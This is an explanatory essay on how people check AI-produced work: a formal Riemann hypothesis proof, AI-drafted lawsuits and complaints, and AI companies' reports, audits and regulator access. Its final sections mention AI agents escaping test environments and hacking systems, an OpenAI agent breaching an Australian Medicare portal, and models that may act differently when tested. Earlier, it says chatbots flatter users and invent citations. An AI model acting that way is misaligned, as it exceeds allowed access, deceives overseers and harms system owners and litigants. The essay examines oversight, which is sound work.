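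On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two much shorter versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried to trim the original by automatically deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, they could remove only about 8% and never got the result to compile. Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead. An ordinary computer can compile the shortest version in one to two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

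A rewrite could easily introduce mistakes, and a human reviewer would normally have to start again, but here the same mechanical tests applied. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the five theorems were stated exactly as before and that six checkers accepted the new proof by the next day. At the original's ratio of code to prose, 76,000 lines would come to about 1,300 pages, which is still long, but a group of specialists could read it.

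Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality and two estimates, but the inequality rests on thirteen assumptions that the draft does not prove. The Lean code proves everything needed, so only the written explanation is incomplete.

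A formal proof can help people understand the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, another reading project, divides the proof into fourteen components. The project used a proof checker to confirm separately that the hypothesis follows if one hard estimate about primes holds. Readers can therefore rely on that part and concentrate on the estimate.

Other mathematicians can now safely use the Riemann hypothesis in their own proofs without understanding why it is true, but they can't do much with the new methods until somebody explains them. In a post of 3 September 2026 about another famous problem, Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Understanding is harder to postpone in software because maintainers have to keep changing the code, so a correct patch that nobody understands would still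 make curl harder to maintain.

### A test for the whole claim

Alpöge's claim was enormous, but people could state it in a few lines they had agreed on beforehand, and a machine could test all of it. A report to curl makes a much smaller claim, but a machine can test only part of it. Running a reproducer can show that curl crashes, but no program can decide whether the crash deserves a security warning, because nobody has written down exactly what a vulnerability is, and the maintainers changed what they counted as one during the autumn.

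This difference also determines who does the work. Alpöge and Claude had to put the proof into a form Lean could check, and if they had failed, mathematicians could have rejected it without reading it. Someone who sends a plausible report to curl leaves the hardest question to the maintainers.

The Riemann proof also had the advantage of fame. Dozens of people offered their time and computers to check one result, whereas curl's few maintainers get a new report every day. Mathematicians also fall behind when they receive many results at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.) More than a month after the release, nobody had systematically checked many of these papers against his questions, although nothing prevented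 it.

Not every mathematical proof comes in a form that a machine can test. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. These readers were using AI to check work done without it, the reverse of the usual situation. But they were alleging errors in a prose argument, so a specialist still had to judge each report, much as curl's maintainers do.

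Even a formal proof can leave people a lot to read if its statement is long. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

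## Records from courts and complaint bodies

curl's maintainers could stop accepting reports for a month, but courts can't stop accepting lawsuits. Judges have to deal with whatever people file, and public bodies that handle complaints have much the same duty to reply. Courts can't easily add staff to keep up either, since only Congress can create more federal judgeships in the US, and it has added few since 1990.

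### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. Cases in which someone represented themselves averaged about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all cases stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8%. Almost all the growth came from people who were suing rather than being sued. It was concentrated in types of case where most of the work is writing the opening document, such as civil rights claims, and there was little growth in patent cases.

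By mid-2025, the typical self-represented case also had more entries in the court's record after 180 days, 23.3 compared with 16.9 before ChatGPT. Together with the increase in cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158%. Cases run by lawyers also had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

Some of the growth has local causes. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100, nearly all of them immigration petitions. Shah and Levy say these litigants chose Vermont strategically and leaving the state out does not change their results.

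*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) allows a rough test of how much AI explains. Cohen-Sasson checked 12,842 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) for features common in AI-written text, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots favour. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also have these features, so only the increase since then suggests AI use. That increase came to about 14% of the complaints that people drafted freely and 4% of those on court forms.

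Self-represented plaintiffs filed 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterward, so about 35% of the later filings are additional. Even if nobody would have filed the AI-written complaints without AI, they would explain well under half of the increase. This comparison is rough because the text sample covers only two types of case and misses people who asked a chatbot whether they had a claim and then wrote the complaint themselves. The timing still suggests that AI played a large part, since the share of self-represented cases was almost flat before ChatGPT and then climbed faster as more people used it.

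AI is a less likely explanation for an earlier rise in state civil cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that these cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and suggests that AI may be the reason. The additional cases make up nearly 10% of the 2023 total, but Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints that year.

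### Measuring AI use in four state courts

State courts handle nearly all US cases. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published what they say is the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts. The study covered four courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers first needed filings that AI had certainly helped to write. They found these in legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges caught someone citing fictitious court decisions, which chatbots are known for inventing. They combined these filings with a set of controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket.

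They then estimated what share of each court's filings looked more like the filings with invented citations than like filings from before ChatGPT. In a simplified example, a detector flags 5% of the old filings, 80% of filings known to involve AI, and 35% of this year's filings. If s is the share of this year's filings that involve AI, then 0.80s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.35, so s is 40%, which is higher than the 35% flagged. This gives the court a better estimate of how common AI use is, but it doesn't identify which filings involved AI.

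In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among complaints from people representing themselves, it rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed also showed signs of AI. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) adds that the study left out debt collection cases and used nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations for calibration.

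The true figures may be higher, because people who edit a chatbot's draft properly may leave fewer traces than the careless AI users who file invented citations. The Stanford researchers call their estimates conservative.

Without calibration, the results depended almost entirely on how the researchers set up the detector. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which leave a detector less evidence to use. Vendors also may not have trained their detectors on legal text.

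Shah and Levy used a commercial detector, Pangram, which flagged 18% of federal complaints from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Pangram is proprietary and that its supporting benchmark contained no legal text. Shah and Levy have a partial answer, because Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints filed between 2019 and 2022. But lawyers wrote a disproportionate share of those complaints, so the test is weaker evidence for complaints by people without lawyers. It also can't show how much AI text Pangram misses.

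### Rules that depend on spotting AI

Suppose a court gives every AI-drafted complaint extra screening. Out of 1,000 complaints, the detector that Stanford tested would flag 100 or 980, depending on its settings. Calibration can correct the total, but the clerk still has to decide which complaints to screen, and screening one by mistake delays somebody's case.

These mistakes would affect some people more than others. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, many of whom represent themselves. In another study it cites, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. A rule of this kind could therefore penalise people who wrote every word themselves and miss those who paraphrased a chatbot's draft. The Stanford researchers quoted in KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for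 People Without Lawyers* (2026) expect detection to get even harder as developers train models to imitate human style.

Asking people to disclose their AI use removes the need for a detector only if they answer honestly. Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. If a lawyer lies, the court will probably find out only when the filing contains an obvious AI mistake.

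Even a perfect AI detector would be of limited use. In Santa Clara it would flag most complaints from self-represented litigants and about a third of those from lawyers, whether the complaints were good or bad. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who was not involved in the study, told Focal News that AI use alone implies nothing about a document's quality.

Courts can look for the errors instead. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* says a database search can reveal citations to nonexistent cases and wrong names for real ones. To catch a misquotation, or a real case that does not support the argument, the checker also needs the text of the decision. The database search is a limited task and works no matter who wrote the filing. Deciding whether a case supports an argument often takes a lawyer's judgement, and Dan Ho, a co-author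 of the Stanford study, worries about AI arguments that nobody should rely on even though they cite real cases.

### Complaints to public bodies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints from the public about companies such as banks and lenders. In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) reports that complaints had increased fivefold by September 2026 and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI, citing the researcher Chris Schmitz. Chen writes for an AI news site and does not give the bureau's counts or the year the increase is measured from, so the figure needs confirming.

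AI is also unlikely to explain all of a rise that large. If complaints rose fivefold, 80% of current complaints are additional. AI could account for all of these only if at least 80% of current complaints involved AI and none of those people could have complained without it. In Santa Clara, 72% of self-represented litigants showed signs of using AI, and many of them would presumably have sued anyway. AI may well have caused much of the increase, but firms that file on customers' behalf or a real rise in bad service could also have contributed. Checking a sample of complaints from each year for AI text would help separate these explanations, if someone first calibrated the detector on consumer complaints.

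The evidence from the UK is mostly what staff say. TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’*, published in November 2026, reports that councils and other public bodies are receiving more complaints, and longer ones, and that many public servants blame chatbots. The bodies' budgets have not grown to match. Some complaints cite sources that are irrelevant or don't exist, and an official has to look these up before replying.

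Counts of complaints do not measure how much longer the complaints have become. If a council received 20% more complaints and each took twice as long to read, its total reading time would rise by 140%. These figures are invented, and the UK reports do not give the ones needed for a real calculation.

### Two rulings that limit AI-assisted filings

In November 2026, a Florida appeals court told the clerk to reject any further filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing had signed them (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). He had filed more than 70 documents in one case since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing" seriously threatened the orderly administration of justice.

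The clerk can apply this order by checking for a lawyer's signature, without having to detect AI. The order also means that a lawyer, who can lose their licence over what they sign, has to approve anything AI writes before it reaches the court. It would be much harsher on someone with a sound claim who couldn't afford a lawyer, which is presumably why the court used it against one person with a long record of filings.

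A Canadian judge took a milder approach in October 2026. In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a man representing himself told the British Columbia Court of Appeal that he had prepared his submissions with AI. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin called judges "a limited human resource" and warned that they will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. She described a growing number of wordy submissions full of legal-sounding language that nobody can understand, and suspected that AI had produced at least some of them.

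Griffin's warning limits how much judges have to write in reply, but somebody still has to read a submission to find out it is irrelevant. It can also leave people without lawyers with no explanation, so they may not learn why they lost and can't easily tell whether the judge understood their argument. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer whom Mach interviewed, says the province already had too few judges to hear every application, so AI is only one cause of the delays.

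### The case for letting people file

Before AI, drafting a complaint was hard enough to keep many people out of court, whether or not they had a good case. Speakers at a Stanford conference in April 2026 said that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer (Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). For them, the alternative to a chatbot is often a web search or nothing.

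AI can also make a judge's job easier. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* describes a US judge, Braswell, who sees some errors in AI-assisted filings but often understands the arguments better than when litigants write alone. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) says many other judges find such cases easier to rule on. Judges may therefore spend less time on each document even as they receive more, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

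Shah and Levy's figures suggest that the additional cases are not much weaker than the old ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were many more cases, quarterly settlements rose from roughly 390 to over 900. Some defendants may have paid only to get rid of a weak claim, but probably not all of them did.

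Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Complaints with signs of AI contained more legal citations than others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. These figures are compatible with Shah and Levy's, because if a fifth of complaints involve AI and judges dismiss those 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.5 points. The figures also don't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People may have used it to file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make a weak claim look strong. The comparison also excludes many recent cases that were still open.

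The share of self-represented cases with court fee waivers, which go to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the people who benefit are not mainly the poorest. But the number of self-represented cases grew by more than half, so if these shares apply to all of them, the number of people with waivers still rose by about 30%. AI does seem to have brought more poor people into court, but most of them still lose, so Cohen-Sasson's distinction between access to drafting and access to remedies is fair.

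### More work and worse decisions

The federal records show a large increase in work, but not whether judges now make worse decisions, and no published study appears to have measured that. Shah and Levy found that cases take as long as before and end in much the same ways. This could mean that judges have kept up their standards, or that they read each filing less carefully and dismiss about 60% of cases out of habit. Appeals would reveal only some mistakes, since many people without lawyers never appeal, and appeal courts defer to trial judges on the facts.

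Courts now process about two and a half times as many entries from self-represented cases in the same 180 days. Many entries are routine and need little of a judge's time. For the rest, judges and their staff must be working longer, giving some work less attention or getting help. Some of that help comes from AI, which Saxena reports over 60% of federal judges have used at least once, although Shah and Levy note that current guidance forbids using it to draft opinions. So the federal records are not a clean test of unassisted judges either.

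At least one worse decision has been documented. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce in which the trial judge issued an order that relied on apparently fake AI citations. A lawyer had drafted the order for the judge to sign, as lawyers often do when courts are busy. An appeals panel noticed and threw the order out. A database search would have exposed the citations at the start, so they got through because of inattention rather than because they were hard to detect.

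Mistakes like this matter most in criminal cases. In August 2026, a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four Nevada County prosecutions (Johnson, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, 2026). By April 2026, Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases of AI errors in court worldwide, about 800 of them in the US, and he told OPB that the rate was still rising (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). His count can't include invented cases that neither side nor the judge noticed, and decisions that relied on them would still stand.

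## What AI companies report and what auditors and regulators can check

AI now does much of the work of developing new AI models. AI developers probably get more help from AI than anyone else, since their staff get the newest models first. People outside a company usually can't read the code, experiments and internal discussions behind its next model, whereas a judge who doubts a court filing can at least read it. Most of what outsiders know about the results of this work comes from the companies themselves.

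### Anthropic's figures on its own work

The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Both figures soon rose. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site.

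If the two figures cover the same code, people probably write much less than the tenth not credited to Claude. That tenth could be as much as 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024 (a tenth of 45), and engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more than before. Anthropic explained in June that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files generated by other software.

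The figures also imply that people can't be reading all this code as carefully as they used to. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes. Reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take 22.5 hours a day. Some of the new code, such as routine tests, may need little reading, but that can't account for most of the difference. People must now either read only a small part of the code closely or read all of it very quickly.

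Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's research on such estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical for a different reason. It argues that a fivefold speedup of researchers' work would double the overall pace of AI progress, whereas Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observed.

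Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code increases research output (Kwa, 2026). If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's effective output more than doubles in all of Kwa's economic models. Some colleagues at METR disagree. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, so even this outside estimate of what Anthropic gains from using Claude relied partly on Claude.

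AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026, Reuters) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. AI took part in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research group, but used ratings from its own models. An outsider would need the underlying records to check whether those ratings were fair.

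Anthropic has reasons to report high figures and reasons to be careful. Nolan (2026) points out that the company published its June account while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that Anthropic's product speeds up its own development. But Anthropic also used that account to call for the option of an industry-wide pause, and such figures attract regulators too. The autumn figures come from a securities filing, and US law makes companies liable for materially false statements in such filings. That is a good reason to believe the counts of lines of code, but it doesn't make them a better measure of research.

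### Human review as the bottleneck

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. At fifteen minutes each, reading 800 fixes would take 200 hours, more than a working month. Anyone could confirm the drop in errors without reading the fixes. The drop is good evidence that the fixes worked, but much weaker evidence that none of them broke something else.

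Claude now reviews every proposed code change at Anthropic before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested this by examining the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

All of those bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement. But the test can't show what would happen if AI review replaced human review, because bugs that human reviewers caught never caused incidents and so weren't in the sample. Anthropic also gave no figure for false alarms. It says some of the world's best engineers wrote that code, so the test was largely of Claude reviewing people's work. Claude now mostly reviews code that Claude wrote, and the experiments on shared mistakes give some reason to expect it to do worse at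 that.

Other signs of quality have a similar weakness. Staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges these sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. That rate would rise if the code got better, but also if tired users stopped noticing what needed correcting. Real improvement is more likely to be the main cause because the rise is so large, but an independent check of sessions that users left uncorrected would show how much of the rise was real.

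Oversight was easier in a project with a clear score. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in scalable oversight. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. People could confirm the score without following every experiment, but they still had to choose the problem and write the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people could not have learned this from the score alone.

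Oversight of the agents is largely automatic. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A billion decisions a month is nearly 400 a second, far too many for people to screen. Spending five minutes on each of the blocked decisions, of which there were at least 21,000, would occupy about eleven people full time. The block rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other decisions should have been blocked.

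### OpenAI's figures and staff testimony

OpenAI publishes different measures, so the two companies are difficult to compare. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

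*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI explains that this figure measures how long agents run, converted into eight-hour days, not how much useful research they do. Time an agent spends stuck on a problem counts as much as time it spends solving one. The figure amounts to about 25 hours of running time per human workday, slightly more than one agent could supply by running around the clock.

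Fortune (2026) reports that, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. A manager could reasonably ask whether someone running agents at more than ten times the median rate can follow what they all do. In November OpenAI added *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which also covers where researchers spend their time and how many lines of code they change. Neither running time nor spending measures oversight. OpenAI could come closer to measuring it by reporting how much of the agents' work a second person had examined.

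Staff have also described how much of their code AI writes, but these are individual accounts rather than measurements. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says AI writes all of his code. A spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% for Anthropic as a whole. One unnamed employee quoted in the company's June account had not written any code for about five months.

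Such remarks don't show that developers have also stopped reading code, since someone who never types a line may still read every line before merging it. The volume figures are better evidence that close reading has become less common. Another employee's remark bears more directly on comprehension. On days when everything breaks, this person wrote, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose which remarks to print, so they don't show how common this experience is. But Anthropic had little to gain from printing this one, which makes it more credible that the experience does happen.

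### Systems that a regulator may not know about

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Anthropic's charts, for example, show staff access to its Mythos Preview model as a separate step before release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and it gives one of the models it assesses no name other than "Model 2". A regulator who wanted to examine that model would first need Anthropic to identify it.

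Most rules on AI models apply from the time of release, so they may not cover models that a company uses only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, does address internal use. It has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models, with the strictest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

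The office therefore gets a regular account of internal risks, which earlier regulators lacked, but this account is a summary of the company's own assessment. SB 53 does not require companies to list all their internal models or give officials a general right to test them. An official who reads that a risk is low can ask questions, but has little to check the answers against. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help more than the summaries if a company leaves something out.

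New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach to internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only once the company has noticed the incident and decided that the law covers it.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On paper, the EU's AI Act provides for both access and skill, because it lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

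The Commission's authority over companies' internal systems is less certain. The EU AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that. In October The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain models during tests, after AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but might have to rely on the company's cooperation to learn about a more capable one still in testing.

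The US federal government also formally relies on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to thirty days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system works like licensing in practice, because the government used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Either way, the thirty days are counted back from a release date, which a model used only for a company's own research does not have.

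### What evaluators found when companies let them in

METR, which ran the developer trials, has had more access to AI companies than most outsiders. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave it full and redacted drafts of a report on the risk that Claude might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers then obtained further unpublished evidence, in writing and in conversation.

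A later review shows that access to a company's internal evidence can expose a weak argument. METR (2026) concluded in May that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's evidence included the survey questions, Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results of the company's monitoring for faster research. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less evidence. Anyone who knew how to design a survey could have seen the faults once they had the questions, even without more technical skill than Anthropic.

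METR's largest assessment so far took place inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its evaluators had internal data and the test scores of unreleased models, and they interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speedup.

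These estimates bear on a commitment the company has made. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as before and AI plausibly explains why. In August the company did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its filing that autumn it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.)

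Part of the disagreement could come from how people attribute the faster progress. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, just short of double. But the policy may require only that AI plausibly explains the doubling, not that it caused all of it, and more access would not settle which reading is correct. The evaluators' range also runs from well below the threshold to well above it.

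The public can't repeat METR's analysis and has to trust METR, much as readers of a company's accounts trust the auditor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact unpublished information, removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions had removed almost nothing important from its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

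METR's report also shows unusually clearly that access to evidence and the skill to interpret it are separate problems. The public mainly lacks access. METR's evaluators saw the redacted evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and they were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to measure this well, rather than that the outsiders were less able.

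### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes four levels of assurance, or how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems, see some unpublished information and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is roughly the best current practice. At the second, they examine the company as well as its systems, get more access and take less on trust. At the third, they check more deeply and more continuously. At the fourth, they could verify the company's claims even if it were trying to deceive them, which might be enough to support an international treaty.

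Each level requires more access and more skill. An auditor who accepts the company's description of its models needs to understand only that description. An auditor who has to rule out deception must know what records should exist, notice which are missing, and test models that may behave differently when they detect a test. At Anthropic, that auditor would also have to deal with the output of 30,000 agents. Reaching the highest level without AI help therefore seems impossible, but using the company's own AI would mean relying on the company being audited. METR's autumn assessment is probably near the second level, since it used internal data and interviews but covered only one question.

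In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations on an ongoing basis, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's securities filing as a commitment to host these evaluators whether or not other companies do the same, while its other proposals for slowing AI development would depend on the rest of the industry.

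US regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks, where they get to know the staff and the systems. These examiners have access by law, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. An evaluator invited by an AI company is in a weaker position, especially if the company can redact the results.

Money can weaken independence as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor, as happens in financial audits. METR says that AI companies have given it access and free use of models. It has still published findings unfavorable to the companies, including its criticism of the February risk report. The harder problem may be the findings that an evaluator never makes because it doesn't want to lose access.

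### Access without the means to judge

Financial auditors have legal access that AI evaluators lack. In the UK, for example, company law entitles auditors to see a company's books at all times and to get explanations from its staff. But auditors have difficulty knowing how well their own new tools work.

In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI, for use in audits. The firms tested and certified tools before staff could use them, but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm might know how often its auditors used a tool but not whether they found more errors with it.

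It is hard to measure how many errors an AI tool misses. Suppose a client has a million accounting entries and the tool flags 200 as suspicious. An auditor can examine all 200 and learn how many are wrong, but to learn what the tool missed, they must search the other 999,800. If they check 300 of those at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate in the unflagged entries is below 1%. But 1% of those entries is nearly 10,000, so thousands of errors could remain. Even an auditor with full access and the skill to judge any single entry can learn little about rare errors from a sample this small.

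An auditor without the tool would have tested only a sample and would probably have missed most of the same errors, so missing them doesn't make the tool worse than what came before. The review found that the firms had not gathered the evidence to compare audits with and without the tool. They could gather it by planting known errors in old accounts or by having a second team audit some accounts without the tool.

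Banks use models to estimate, for instance, how likely a borrower is to repay, and US regulators expect them to manage the risk that a model is wrong. Guidance from 2011 called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who are independent of the model's builders, competent to find its limits and influential enough to get the model changed. Any overseer needs the same independence, competence and influence.

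The regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications therefore has no specific federal advice on how to challenge the model. Examiners can still inspect the system and object to unsafe practices under their general powers, but they have no agreed standard for judging what they see. One argument for waiting is that detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon require banks to run useless tests. In the meantime, each examiner has to decide what counts as a competent challenge to a language model, and examiners may decide differently.

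Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether staff can explain AI-written work. Such tests could help here too, but only if the overseers can recognise a good explanation.

### A breach in Australia and a discovery confirmed in Britain

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

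For those three months, expertise in AI would not have helped Australian officials question OpenAI, because they didn't know there was anything to ask about. The portal belonged to the government, though, and the government's own records may have held traces of the break-in. If so, officials had some of the evidence but did not notice or recognise it, which is a failure of monitoring. OpenAI's records would still have been the only way to learn that the intruder was an AI agent and what task it had been given.

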